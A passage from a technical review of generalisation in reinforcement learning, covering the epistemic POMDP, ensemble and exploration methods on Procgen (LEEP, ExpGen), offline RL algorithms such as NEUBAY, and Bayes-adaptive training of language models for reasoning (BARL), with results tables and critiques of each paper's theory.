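| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Masking the hole worked best, but moderate noise in the image also helped. With too much noise, the demonstrators often failed, and so did the robot. The researchers trained only one network for each noise level, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The improvement on the new shapes, from about 20% to nearly 100%, is much too large to be due to chance.

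Zisselman and colleagues also bound how much less reward the student gets on average than the optimal policy for each task. One term of the bound is proportional to √(I/m), where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I measures how much information about the task the demonstrator uses. Halving I therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Another term grows with how often the demonstrator's actions differ from the optimal ones. This term can be zero in a maze where only reaching the goal counts, because a slow search gets as much reward as the shortest route. In the two-door example it is not zero, because the blindfolded demonstrator gives up 0.1 of reward to get information that an informed one already has.

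How much the blindfold should hide depends on the task. If it hides too little, the demonstrator doesn't need to search, and if it hides too much, the search becomes almost random. Zisselman and colleagues leave open how to find the best balance.

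## Generalising from a few hundred training levels

Maze and Heist, the games in which blindfolded demonstrators made better teachers, belong to Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents this suite of 16 games mainly as a test of generalisation. At each step the agent sees a 64 × 64-pixel colour image and chooses one of 15 actions. Levels differ in appearance, such as the colour of the characters, and in layout, such as the position of the walls in Maze or the keys in Heist.

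In the Procgen experiments below, agents usually train on 200 easy levels and then play levels from the full distribution. Zisselman and colleagues trained ten agents per game with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. In Maze, where solving a level earns 10 points, the agents averaged 9.1 on training levels and 5.6 on new ones. A trivial policy scores about 5, so very little of their skill carried over. In Heist, the average fell from 6.1 to 2.4, below the trivial policy's score of 3.5.

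### From several policies to one

Ghosh and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP) to reduce this loss. Suppose a developer has n environments M₁, …, Mₙ drawn from the posterior. The aim is a single policy π with a high average return over all of them:

J(π) = (1/n) Σ J_i(π)

Ghosh and colleagues train a separate policy π_i in each environment, which is an ordinary MDP problem, and then combine the n policies into one. Their Proposition 6.1 limits how much return the combination can lose. For memoryless policies,

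J(π) ≥ (1/n) Σ J_i(π_i) − [ √2 · r_max / ((1 − γ)² n) ] · Σ E_i[ √KL(π_i ‖ π) ]

Here r_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and E_i is an average over the states that π_i visits in M_i. The proof has four steps:

1. Replacing π_i with π in environment M_i changes the return by 1/(1 − γ) times an average difference in action values. The average covers the states that π_i visits, and compares the actions π_i would choose there with those π would choose, assuming that the agent follows π afterwards.
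2. No action value is larger than r_max/(1 − γ) in size. The difference in each state is therefore at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that total difference to √(2·KL).
4. Averaging over the n environments gives the bound.

The bound is high if every π_i does well in its own environment and one policy can imitate them all. Policies trained separately may not meet the second condition. In the earlier example with two ways to switch, "switch 1" is best in environment A and "switch 2" in environment B, and no single policy can imitate both.

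Proposition 6.2 therefore trains the policies together and penalises disagreement. Let f be a rule that combines n policies into one and returns π if all n are equal to π. The objective is to maximise

(1/n) Σ J_i(π_i) − α Σ E_i[ √KL(π_i ‖ f(π₁, …, πₙ)) ]

If α is at least √2 · r_max / ((1 − γ)² n), the combined policy is the best memoryless policy for the n environments. This is because setting all n policies to the best memoryless policy, π*, makes the penalty zero and the objective equal to J(π*), so the objective's maximum is at least J(π*). By Proposition 6.1, the combined policy's return is at least this maximum, and therefore at least J(π*).

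In the switching example with a discount factor of 0.9, α must be at least 141. If both policies always stay, the objective is 0. If each takes the better switch for its own environment, both earn 10, but the combined policy chooses between the switches with equal probability, and at α = 141 the penalty of 1.67α lowers the objective to about −225. Staying therefore scores higher, which is correct because the combined policy loses 0.5 per step. With α = 1, the two switching policies would score 8.3, and training would select them over staying.

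### The LEEP algorithm

To apply this to Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues needed a substitute for the posterior samples and a choice of f. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create four sets of levels by drawing from the 200 training levels with replacement. A set of 200 draws contains about 127 different levels.
2. Assign one policy network to each set, and let it play only levels from that set.
3. Update each policy with PPO, adding the penalty α · KL(π_i ‖ π), where π is the combined policy.
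4. After training, act according to the normalised maximum of the four policies:

π(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′ | s)

Suppose three policies assign probability 1 to going left and a fourth assigns probability 1 to going right. Averaging them gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, while the normalised maximum gives 0.5 to each. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum because it keeps any action to which at least one policy gives a high probability. In the guessing game, if two labels had posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the square-root rule would give 0.63 and 0.37, which are between the results of the two methods.

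The researchers compared LEEP with PPO on four games where earlier work had found a large generalisation gap, with five runs per game. The four LEEP policies together received as much experience as the single PPO policy. LEEP had clearly higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, it matched PPO and varied less between runs. When they reduced the number of training mazes to 50, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from, but LEEP's did not.

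In Maze, the penalty and the maximum both contributed to the result. Four policies trained without the penalty and then mixed did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Replacing the maximum with an average also lowered the test return. Distral, a similar method for learning several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster but did not bring the same improvement on new ones.

When Zisselman and colleagues compared the methods on all 16 Procgen games, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in only three: Maze, Heist and BigFish. In Dodgeball it was slightly behind after 25 million training steps and ahead after 50 million. In Miner it scored 1.1, compared with 7.8 for PPO. LEEP also scored only 1.9 on Miner's training levels, where PPO scored 11.3, so poor generalisation was not the main cause. Doubling the training did not help. One possible reason is that Ghosh and colleagues chose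 the penalty weight by trying four values on Maze alone.

### Where LEEP departs from the theory

LEEP's policies are memoryless, so the agent can avoid repeating an error only by acting at random. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP would generally use memory, but Proposition 6.2 guarantees only the best memoryless policy.

The penalty is also much weaker than the proposition requires. With four policies and a discount factor of 0.999, the value Zisselman and colleagues used, α would have to be at least 350,000 times r_max. Ghosh and colleagues set it to 1. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because LEEP penalises the divergence itself instead of its square root and PPO's loss is on a different scale from the return, but the guarantee still does not cover the algorithm Ghosh and colleagues ran.

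The substitute for the posterior is a more serious departure. Environments drawn from a posterior should differ in what happens in unseen levels. LEEP's four samples contain only training levels, and a maze has the same walls and goal in every sample that includes it. A policy that has mastered all 200 levels is therefore optimal in all four samples, and four copies of it would maximise LEEP's objective because they would never differ. That policy could still be overfitted in the way LEEP is supposed to avoid, so Proposition 6.2 cannot explain why LEEP generalises better.

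A more likely explanation is that each policy's training set leaves out some levels that the others include. About three-quarters of the levels a policy trains on are missing from at least one of the other three policies' sets. On those levels, the penalty pulls the policy towards what the others do, which may discourage solutions that depend on having memorised the level. If so, LEEP works more like a regulariser (a restraint on overfitting) than like a solver for the epistemic POMDP.

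### Exploring when the policies disagree

Disagreement between LEEP's policies leads to random actions, which rarely take an agent far in a maze. Zisselman and colleagues' method, ExpGen, hands control to a policy trained to explore. That policy's reward at each step is

r(s_t) = log ‖ s_t − s_near ‖

where s_near is the second most similar image from earlier in the same episode, and both images are at reduced resolution. The agent earns more if it keeps reaching places that look different from those it has already visited. In Maze it learned to visit every reachable square and to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

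Exploration carried over to new levels far better than reward-seeking did. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring agent scored 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training ones, while an agent trained to reach the goal scored 38.8% lower. The figures were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. The 1.7% may be low, because in another set of Maze runs the exploration gap ranged from 7.7% to 19.7%, depending on which earlier image served as s_near. In Maze, the agent scored over 90% as high on exploration as a hand-written wall-following program, so the small gap does not come from exploring badly on training and new levels alike.

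Zisselman and colleagues suggest that reward leads an agent to one route that a network can memorise in each level, while exploration is more varied. They also point out that a policy trained without the game's reward contains no information about where the rewards were. They leave open whether exploration is also less sensitive to differences in how levels work.

At test time, ExpGen combines the exploration policy with ten memoryless policies trained for reward:

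1. Each of the ten policies chooses an action.
2. If enough of them choose the same action, the agent takes it. The threshold is 6 in Maze and 8 in Heist.
3. Otherwise, the exploration policy acts for a random number of steps. A fixed number could leave the agent moving back and forth between two squares, with the exploration policy undoing what the others had agreed on.

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best method. In Heist it reached 74%. The table below shows average scores on new levels for some of the games. IDAAC is an earlier method that trains an agent to ignore irrelevant features of the image. The last column shows results for ExpGen when its reward-seeking policies are trained with IDAAC instead of PPO.

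| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Most of the improvement in Maze depends on what the agent does when the policies disagree. If it acts at random then, it scores only 6.2. A single policy trained on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward did at best somewhat better than PPO, and it always did worse than ExpGen.

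However, exploration is not useful in every game. In five of the 16, including CoinRun, the researchers set the threshold to 1. A single policy's choice always meets that threshold, so the exploration policy never takes over. The researchers also warn that exploring at test time is risky where one wrong action can be disastrous.

Unlike the zookeeper, who gathers information by peeking through windows, ExpGen explores a maze that is fully visible from the start. Its ten reward-seeking policies have no memory, so exploring cannot change how they respond to a given image. It only moves the agent to another square, where the policies may agree again on an action. If that action is wrong, they cannot learn from the result.

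### Planning when the policy is uncertain

An agent could also respond to uncertainty by stopping to plan. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) combined a PPO policy with a small language model in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. They trained the policy on 100 maps and tested it on new ones. While the policy acts, the language model proposes a sequence of moves, and a hand-written simulator checks that the plan is safe and reaches the goal.

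The agent measures its uncertainty by running the policy network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the resulting action probabilities. If they differ too much, the agent waits for a plan, up to a time limit. Once it has a plan that passes the checks, it follows the plan instead of the policy.

| Map | PPO alone | Language model alone | PPO with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
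| 6 × 6 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 6 × 6, slippery | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The comparison also included ASK, a method that requests a single action from the language model whenever the policy is uncertain. ASK scored 0.63 on the slippery map and 0.74 on the larger one, slightly lower than PPO alone. As with random actions in Maze, detecting uncertainty helps little if the agent has no good way to act on it.

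These results provide less evidence about what an agent can do without extra knowledge, because the simulator contains rules of the game that PPO had to learn by trial and error. An ordinary search program with the same simulator might also do well, but Gavenski and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. They also did not test their method on Procgen.

### Appearance and representation

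In BigFish and Plunder, the PPO agent seems to generalise poorly for a simpler reason, mainly that its network responds to colours and other irrelevant details. IDAAC raises the BigFish score from 2.9 to 18.5 without exploring at test time, and adding ExpGen brings no further gain.

In Maze, IDAAC scores the same as PPO. Zisselman and colleagues explain that the agent can't ignore the layout because the right route depends on it. Their hidden-wall maze is an extreme case. Its image contains almost nothing irrelevant, yet the agent still memorised its training levels.

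A Bayesian could also explain the BigFish result by uncertainty. An agent that has seen only a few colours cannot rule out that a new colour means something, and a prior that treats colour as irrelevant removes this uncertainty before the game starts. IDAAC and ExpGen would then be complementary, because IDAAC would reduce the agent's uncertainty and ExpGen would help it act on what remains. But if every generalisation failure counts as uncertainty, the epistemic POMDP no longer makes a distinctive prediction about BigFish. It is more useful to ask whether a developer gains more from improving the network or from changing how the agent behaves when it may be wrong.

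Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical argument for improving the representation. In one of their examples, an agent on an endless grid learns after each move only whether it got closer to the goal or further away. It can find the goal almost as fast as possible by sorting its history into eight directions of movement. These categories work at any distance, so an agent trained within three steps of the goal could use them much further away. Mustakim and Lehnert derive a bound on the loss in new tasks that suggests using fewer such categories, but they do not show that standard training would discover the right ones.

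### Averaging distilled policies

An ensemble can also improve generalisation simply by averaging out the errors of individual networks. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent, then train several new networks to copy it and average their outputs. Their theory covers tasks with a symmetry, such as a robot arm that has to reach a goal from any direction around it. If the teacher is optimal in training, then with high probability the students' loss in new variants is at most a constant times

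κ · C₁ + C₂ / √N

where N is the number of students and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The quantity κ measures how far a new variant can be from the nearest training variant, so it shrinks as the training directions cover the circle more densely. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and smooth rewards and dynamics.

With four training directions, the robot arm's average return in new directions was 0.78 for one student network, 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. A single student trained on eight directions reached 1.11. Doubling the number of training directions therefore helped more than using a hundred students instead of one.

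In Four Rooms, a small grid world without an obvious symmetry, ten students that copied the teacher from a wide range of starting positions did significantly better on new levels than the teacher. The method took only about 12% more environment steps than training the teacher alone.

The students in the theory are deterministic, so the predicted improvement does not come from randomness, memory or information-gathering. An ensemble beating a single network is therefore not by itself evidence of implicit partial observability. The Four Rooms results are less clear because the students there output action probabilities. Averaging these makes the agent more random wherever the students disagree, and a memoryless agent should also act more randomly when it is uncertain.

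### Too little exploration during training

An agent may also fail in new levels because it has seen too little of the training levels. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrate this on a 5 × 5 grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent always starts in one corner during training and in another during the test, but the goal stays in the same place. The agent stores a separate value Q(s, a) for every square and action in a table, so a neural network's representation cannot explain the failure.

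One agent usually takes the best action it knows and occasionally a random one. A second agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log t / N(s, a) )

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and c controls how much it explores. The second term favours actions the agent has rarely tried. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new one. The first had little reason to learn about squares away from its usual path.

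Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to Procgen with EDE, a method that trains several networks to predict the distribution of returns and explores where their predictions differ. Suppose two levels look alike, so every network predicts a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The networks agree, and more data would not reduce the uncertainty, so EDE has no reason to explore further. If half the networks predict 0 and the other half predict 10, more data should reduce the uncertainty, so EDE explores. EDE was the first method to match the best results on Procgen by deriving its policy from estimated returns without learning a model of the environment.

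This explanation concerns a different gap in the agent's knowledge. In the epistemic POMDP, the agent knows its training levels fully and is uncertain only about unseen ones, whereas Jiang and colleagues' first agent doesn't know its own training level. More exploration would fill that gap, but it might not teach an agent to read a maze with a new layout.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that one policy is optimal in every level. This is compatible with the epistemic POMDP, even though partial observability makes no difference if one policy is optimal in every plausible environment. A policy that is optimal in every maze may exist, but the agent may not be able to identify it from 200 examples.

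Exploring more during training has not helped consistently. *Explore-Go* (2024) starts each training episode with a period of pure exploration, so the main agent begins from a wider range of positions. In many Procgen games, this had no effect or slowed training. The researchers suspect their exploration agent was too weak, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation.

The number of training levels also affects exploration. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents often score higher on the training levels when there are more of them. It also reports that eight of the games become hard exploration problems if the agent trains on a single difficult level. An agent trained on few levels may therefore do badly on new ones both because it learned less in training and because it is uncertain about what it has not seen.

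### Telling the explanations apart

In the FashionMNIST game, one of the modified agents scored higher than the DQN agent, and the difference must come from how it acts after an error. It made the same first guess as the DQN agent and guessed at random only after an error, so better image recognition cannot explain its higher score. Poor exploration cannot explain the DQN agent's repeated errors either, because Ghosh and colleagues gave it a record of every possible guess for every training image before it started learning.

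No Procgen experiment is as well controlled. Replacing random actions with exploration raised the Maze score from 6.2 to 8.2, but the exploration policy has its own network, and the score may have risen because that network is better at recognising walls. A further experiment could switch to the exploration policy equally often but at random moments. If the improvement comes from acting on uncertainty, switching when the policies disagree should work better than switching at random.

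Other changes to Maze would test the rival explanations:

- Give the agent a list of wall positions instead of an image. If the gap closes, the problem was visual recognition.
- Change only the colours in the test levels, and then only the layouts. A drop in the first test would show a missing invariance.
- Start training episodes from every square of the same 200 mazes. If too little exploration causes the gap, most of it should disappear, but uncertainty about new layouts would remain.
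- Increase the number of training mazes. If ExpGen helps because the agent is uncertain, its advantage over PPO should shrink as the policies learn to read new mazes and disagree less often.

Simply adding memory to an agent is a poor test of whether the best policy needs it. In Maze, PPO scored 5.4 with a recurrent network and 5.6 without one, but an agent that can learn to read its training mazes perfectly has no need to remember failed routes, and so has no incentive to learn how during training.

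A fairer test would divide the training mazes in half. Networks would first learn to read the mazes in one half and suggest moves, and would then be frozen. A recurrent policy and a memoryless one would train on the other half, given only the suggested moves and the agent's position. Many suggestions would be wrong, as they are in new mazes, so the recurrent policy could learn to try something else after a failure. It might still memorise the second half, so the test would need many mazes. If the recurrent policy then did better than the memoryless one in mazes that neither had seen, better vision could not be the reason, because both would use the same frozen networks.

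## Fixed datasets and language-model reasoning

In the Procgen experiments, an agent could practise on its training levels without limit. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, such as a log of car journeys, without acting in the environment. Even if there is only one environment, the recordings don't show what would have happened after actions that nobody took.

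*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) treats learning from a fixed dataset as an epistemic POMDP. The plausible environments behave alike on the recorded states and actions but may differ everywhere else.

One of their examples is a driver who learns routes from recorded journeys that mostly followed main roads. A side street may be quicker, but few of the journeys cover it. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes and the side street takes 15 if it is clear. If it is blocked, the driver finds out after 5 minutes, turns back, and arrives after 40 minutes in total. With a 30% chance of a blockage, trying the side street first takes 22.5 minutes on average.

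The driver needs memory to be sure of avoiding the blocked street after turning back. Ghosh and colleagues prove that for some datasets, every memoryless policy, however cautious, performs far worse than the best policy with memory.

They also work out what the policy has to remember. For each environment M, it needs the ratio of its current probability to its probability before the episode:

b(M) = P(M | h, D) / P(M | D)

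where h is the history of the test episode. A driver who finds the side street blocked gives weight 1/0.3, or about 3.3, to environments with a blockage and 0 to the others. The current state and these weights are enough to choose the best action.

### The worst case and the average

The driver would take the side street under the Bayesian objective because it is quicker on average. Under the robust objective, the driver would take the main road, because in the worst plausible environment it takes 30 minutes and the side street takes 40.

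Some offline algorithms apply the robust principle by allowing only actions that appear in the dataset. Ni and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst case in a set of environments where any untried action leads to a state the agent can never leave. In the worst of these environments, the agent receives the lowest possible reward forever after an untried action. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is as bad as receiving the lowest reward 100 times at once.

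Other algorithms subtract a penalty λU(a) from the reward, where U(a) measures uncertainty about action a. In Ni and colleagues' two-armed bandit, the data cover only one arm, which gives a reward half the time. The fitted reward models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unfamiliar arm as for the familiar one. The penalty stays the same however often the agent pulls the arm during a simulated episode. If λ times the difference in uncertainty between the arms exceeded 0.5, the agent would avoid the unfamiliar arm even if every pull were rewarded.

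The amount of reward lost through this caution depends on the agent's prior. Suppose every reward probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the unfamiliar arm, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A simple adaptive policy pulls that arm ten times and continues pulling it only if it gives a reward at least six times.

| Policy | Average return | Return if the unfamiliar arm never pays |
|---|---|---|
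| Always pull the familiar arm | 50 | 50 |
| Try the other arm ten times, then choose | 60.2 | 45 |
| Know both probabilities in advance | 62.5 | 50 |

The ten trial pulls don't reduce the average return, because under this prior the unfamiliar arm also gives a reward half the time. They reduce the return by 5 in the worst case, so a policy optimized for the robust objective skips them.

Planning for the worst case doesn't always rule out exploration. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent must leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and an image indicates which door is open. As in the guessing game, the agent may misread the image. Trying each door in turn guarantees an exit within four attempts, so it is a good policy under either objective. The objectives lead to different policies for the bandit because testing the unfamiliar arm can reduce the return, and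 in the worst environment no later gain offsets that loss.

### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), applies the average objective to larger problems. Training has four steps:

1. Train 100 networks to predict the next state and reward, as a stand-in for the posterior.
2. Draw one network, and choose a point in a recorded trajectory along with the history up to that point.
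3. Let a recurrent policy continue from there inside the chosen network. Stop when the episode ends or when the 100 networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
4. Train the policy and a critic on a mixture of recorded and simulated experience.

Here the networks' disagreement ends a simulated run but does not reduce the reward. The policy can therefore learn to try uncertain actions as long as the networks still make usable predictions.

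Without a penalty, the critic tends to overestimate the return of untried actions, and training then pushes the policy towards them. Long simulated runs reduce this problem. After H simulated steps, the estimated return is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ · (critic's estimate)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Earlier algorithms usually stopped their runs after 1 to 20 steps because prediction errors build up. In most of the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's run lengths was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. Normalising the activations inside each network helped by limiting how much the predicted state could change in one step.

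Stopping earlier lowered the average score on the 12 walking and running datasets from the D4RL benchmark. The score was 80.1 with the standard threshold, 45.1 when runs stopped at a level of disagreement that 1% of the recorded data exceeded, and 22.5 when they stopped at a level that 10% exceeded. In the runs that failed, the critic greatly overestimated the agent's returns.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of the cautious method with the highest average on each benchmark. For the hand and maze tasks, the comparison covers only methods that learn a model of the environment.

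| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the lower average in all four groups, but it set a new best score on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The best score rose from 95.5 to 106.4 on one walking dataset and from 5.0 to 14.4 on a hammering task. NEUBAY also did better than most earlier Bayesian-inspired methods. On the 11 D4RL walking and running datasets with scores for both, it averaged 82.5, compared with 72.7 for APE-V, the algorithm from the 2022 paper by Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues. APE-V uses a cautious method to train its estimates of return, so its results don't test the average objective alone.

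All these scores relied on tuning in the true environment, which a developer who has only a dataset can't do. Ni and colleagues chose two training settings for each dataset by measuring the policy's performance there. This is common practice, and the methods they compared against did the same, but it gives the algorithm information about the environment that the dataset lacks. Ni and colleagues suggest selecting the settings with the learned posterior instead, but leave that to future work.

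### When caution is better

The quality and variety of the data help explain where NEUBAY did well. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate variety, and only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and little variety. If the recorded behaviour is already good, there is less to gain from departing from it. Narrow data also make it harder to train networks whose disagreements represent the real possibilities.

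Adding a penalty to NEUBAY sometimes helped a great deal, raising the score on one hopping-robot dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. But on the four maze datasets where the algorithm had any success, even a small penalty reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. Across the D4RL walking and running datasets, small penalties made almost no difference, while the largest reduced the average to 57.4. So knowing that a dataset is narrow isn't enough to decide whether an agent should be cautious.

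Caution is easier to justify when mistakes are irreversible, since a robot may be destroyed in its first experiment. The average objective also relies on the posterior, which may give too little probability to a disaster that is absent from the data.

If a developer can list the possible environments exactly, the robust objective can provide a guarantee that covers only those environments. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent policy and convert it into a controller with a finite number of memory states. They can then compute the controller's exact return in every listed environment, add the environment with the lowest return to the training set, and repeat. The controller may still use its memory to adapt.

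### From recorded data to language models

Developers also train language models on a fixed collection of text before letting them learn from feedback. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that training on fixed data should prepare a policy to keep improving. They say the policy should remember what has happened, try uncertain actions and correct its mistakes.

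They cite evidence that later reinforcement learning often changes how common existing behaviours are without reliably producing new ones. A strategy that becomes too rare during the first stage may then be hard to recover. If a model uses a helpful strategy once in 1,000 attempts and training samples five solutions per problem, the strategy will appear for only about one problem in 200, so training has few chances to reward it.

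### Why a model might not learn to reconsider

According to *Beyond Markovian*, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a language model no reason to reconsider its answers if it can immediately answer every training problem correctly. In a supporting experiment, a model limited to 32 tokens per answer trained repeatedly on the same problems using GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several answers to each problem. The model learned to skip its reasoning and give only the answer. Its training accuracy eventually matched that of a version allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems.

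This is the same kind of failure as recalling a route in a training maze, and it shows that memorising answers can earn the full training reward. The token limit left little room for reasoning, so the result does not establish that ordinary training usually leads to memorisation.

The paper also proves that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than a memoryless one. The agent searches a binary tree with T levels of choices, and a reward is equally likely to be at any of the 2ᵀ end points. After each failure it returns to the top. An adaptive agent rules out each end point it has tried, so it always finds the reward given enough time. According to the proof, the best memoryless policy succeeds with probability 1/2ᵀ.

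That figure is correct for a deterministic policy, which follows the same path every time. But the proof applies it to random policies too, even though they can reach a different end point after each return to the top. With ten levels there are 1,024 end points. Given 1,024 attempts, a policy that chooses at random succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a deterministic policy and 100% for elimination. As in the guessing game, choosing at random therefore provides most of elimination's advantage over a deterministic policy without using memory.

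### Training with several possible answers

The paper's algorithm, BARL (Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning), tries to reward useful changes of strategy during training. It treats each possible answer to a problem as a separate hypothesis about the environment:

1. The model writes five solutions to a problem. Their final answers and the known correct answer become the hypotheses.
2. The algorithm divides each solution into steps of 128 tokens and measures how much each step changes the model's probability of giving each answer.
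3. It weights each hypothesis by the model's current probability of that answer and by how well the hypothesis fits the earlier steps.
4. It calculates the value of the next step under each hypothesis, and trains the model on the weighted sum of these values.

For hypothesis i, each earlier step multiplies the weight by

exp(−β |r − r_i|)

where r is the change in the probability of the correct answer, r_i is the change in the probability of answer i, and β controls how strongly a mismatch counts. Suppose a step makes a wrong answer 0.3 more likely and the correct one 0.2 less likely. With β = 1, the weight of the wrong answer falls by a factor of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. After three such steps it is down to 22% of what it would otherwise have been. A plausible wrong answer can therefore earn credit early in a solution, but the credit declines if the model keeps pursuing it.

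In a small experiment, a model had to write the digit in its prompt three times in a row, using at most 29 digits. The prompts were 0 and 1 in training and 2 in the test. These three digits form 27 possible triplets, and a 29-digit sequence is just long enough to contain them all. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training solutions and failed on the new prompt. A model trained with BARL learned, as intended, to move on to a new triplet after each failure, and generalised well.

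BARL had an advantage in this comparison because its training signal rewarded any untried triplet from a list of candidates, which included 222, the answer to the test problem. Shortening the list to 000, 111 and 222 made learning faster and more accurate. The result shows that a model can learn elimination when it is rewarded for eliminating from a suitable list, but someone has to supply that list.

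The paper then trained three small language models on mathematics problems. The table gives their average percentage accuracy on four sets of test problems. Both BARL and the "progress" method reward steps that make the correct answer more likely, but only BARL also takes other answers into account.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
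| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

Comparison with the progress method isolates the effect of considering several answers, which is a gain of about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small and based on three training runs per method, and the paper reports each method's results at the point in training where its average accuracy was highest.

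The saving in tokens was larger. In tests with the smallest model, BARL needed up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO to reach the same accuracy. The model reflected most often before any of this training, when it was least accurate, so the number of reflections is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

### Memory, computation and feedback

A language model receives the whole text so far, including its earlier attempts, before it writes the next token. Ordinary models therefore have memory, although the contrast between "Markovian" and Bayes-adaptive training suggests they don't. *Beyond Markovian* acknowledges this and says that the remaining difference is the history of rewards. At test time there are no rewards, so a model trained with BARL has the same information as one trained with GRPO. The two methods differ only in the behaviour they encourage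 during training.

Without a reward, a model that reconsiders its answer by writing another line of algebra sees only its own output, whereas an agent that finds a door still locked gets new evidence from outside. An ideal Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from its own output, because the problem already determines the answer and the agent's choice of words is no evidence about it. A real model's confidence changes because the extra text lets it do more computation.

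Extra computation can still reveal errors. A model that has solved an equation can check the solution by substituting it back in, and checking is often easier than solving. Ni and colleagues likewise note in their position paper that an agent can improve without rewards if its observations are informative. But a model that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one has no reliable way to decide when to change its answer, however well it has learned to switch strategies.

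Limited computation also weakens the claim that ordinary training gives a model no reason to reconsider its answers. The theorem assumes that the best policy can give the correct answer directly. If a problem needs intermediate steps, a longer solution with checks can earn more reward during training too. Models also make mistakes during training, partly because developers sample their answers at random, and correcting those mistakes earns reward. The claim is strongest for training problems that a model can memorise and weakest for hard problems that it sees only once.

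*First Try Matters* (2025) examined how reasoning models' answers to mathematics problems changed after their first attempt. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer instead of correcting it. Reflection may still be worth the extra tokens, since correcting one answer in 20 would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points.

*First Try Matters* reports that models reflected more on easier problems, whereas a policy that weighed the value of information would usually check more when it was less certain. *Beyond Markovian* reports fewer reflections on easier problems, but it searched for keywords while *First Try Matters* counted candidate answers, so the two results may measure different behaviour.

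### Language models that can test their guesses

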